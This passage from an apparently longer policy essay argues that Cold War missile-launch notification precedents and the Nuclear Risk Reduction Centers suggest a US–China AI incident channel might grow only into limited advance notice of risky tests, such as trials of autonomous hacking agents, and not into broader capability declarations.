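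The Cold War precedent is weaker than it looks, because the duty to give notice expanded only from some missile tests to more of them. Launch notices always concerned events the other side could see and might mistake for an attack. The two governments also gave notice of new types of missile, but only under treaties that limited their arsenals and allowed inspections. Those notices stopped in 2023, while the launch notices continued. Governments had also chosen which warnings to promise, and they mostly promised ones that required little sacrifice. The long life of the launch notices is therefore poor evidence that a warning requiring more sacrifice would last.

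A wider duty also has little political support. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), its ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to prevent them from spreading improperly. Both governments are therefore trying to restrict what the other can learn or buy. An incident channel might reduce the pressure for anything more ambitious, since leaders could point to it as proof that they were already cooperating.

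The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have taken on new subjects, but the most relevant one, cyberattacks, is still a kind of incident. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use the centers for messages about such attacks, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The equipment was easy to reuse because sending the warning gave away no American advantage.

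A more natural next step for the AI channel would be advance notice of risky tests. A large trial of autonomous hacking agents could spill onto foreign networks and look like an attack, much as a missile test can. The state running the test could give the date and a way to recognise its agents without disclosing how it had trained them, and the other side would have good reason to want the notice. Such notices would bring the two governments closer to warning each other before an event. But they would reveal much less about who was ahead than the declarations Daley proposes, and a state could send all of them while keeping its largest training run secret.
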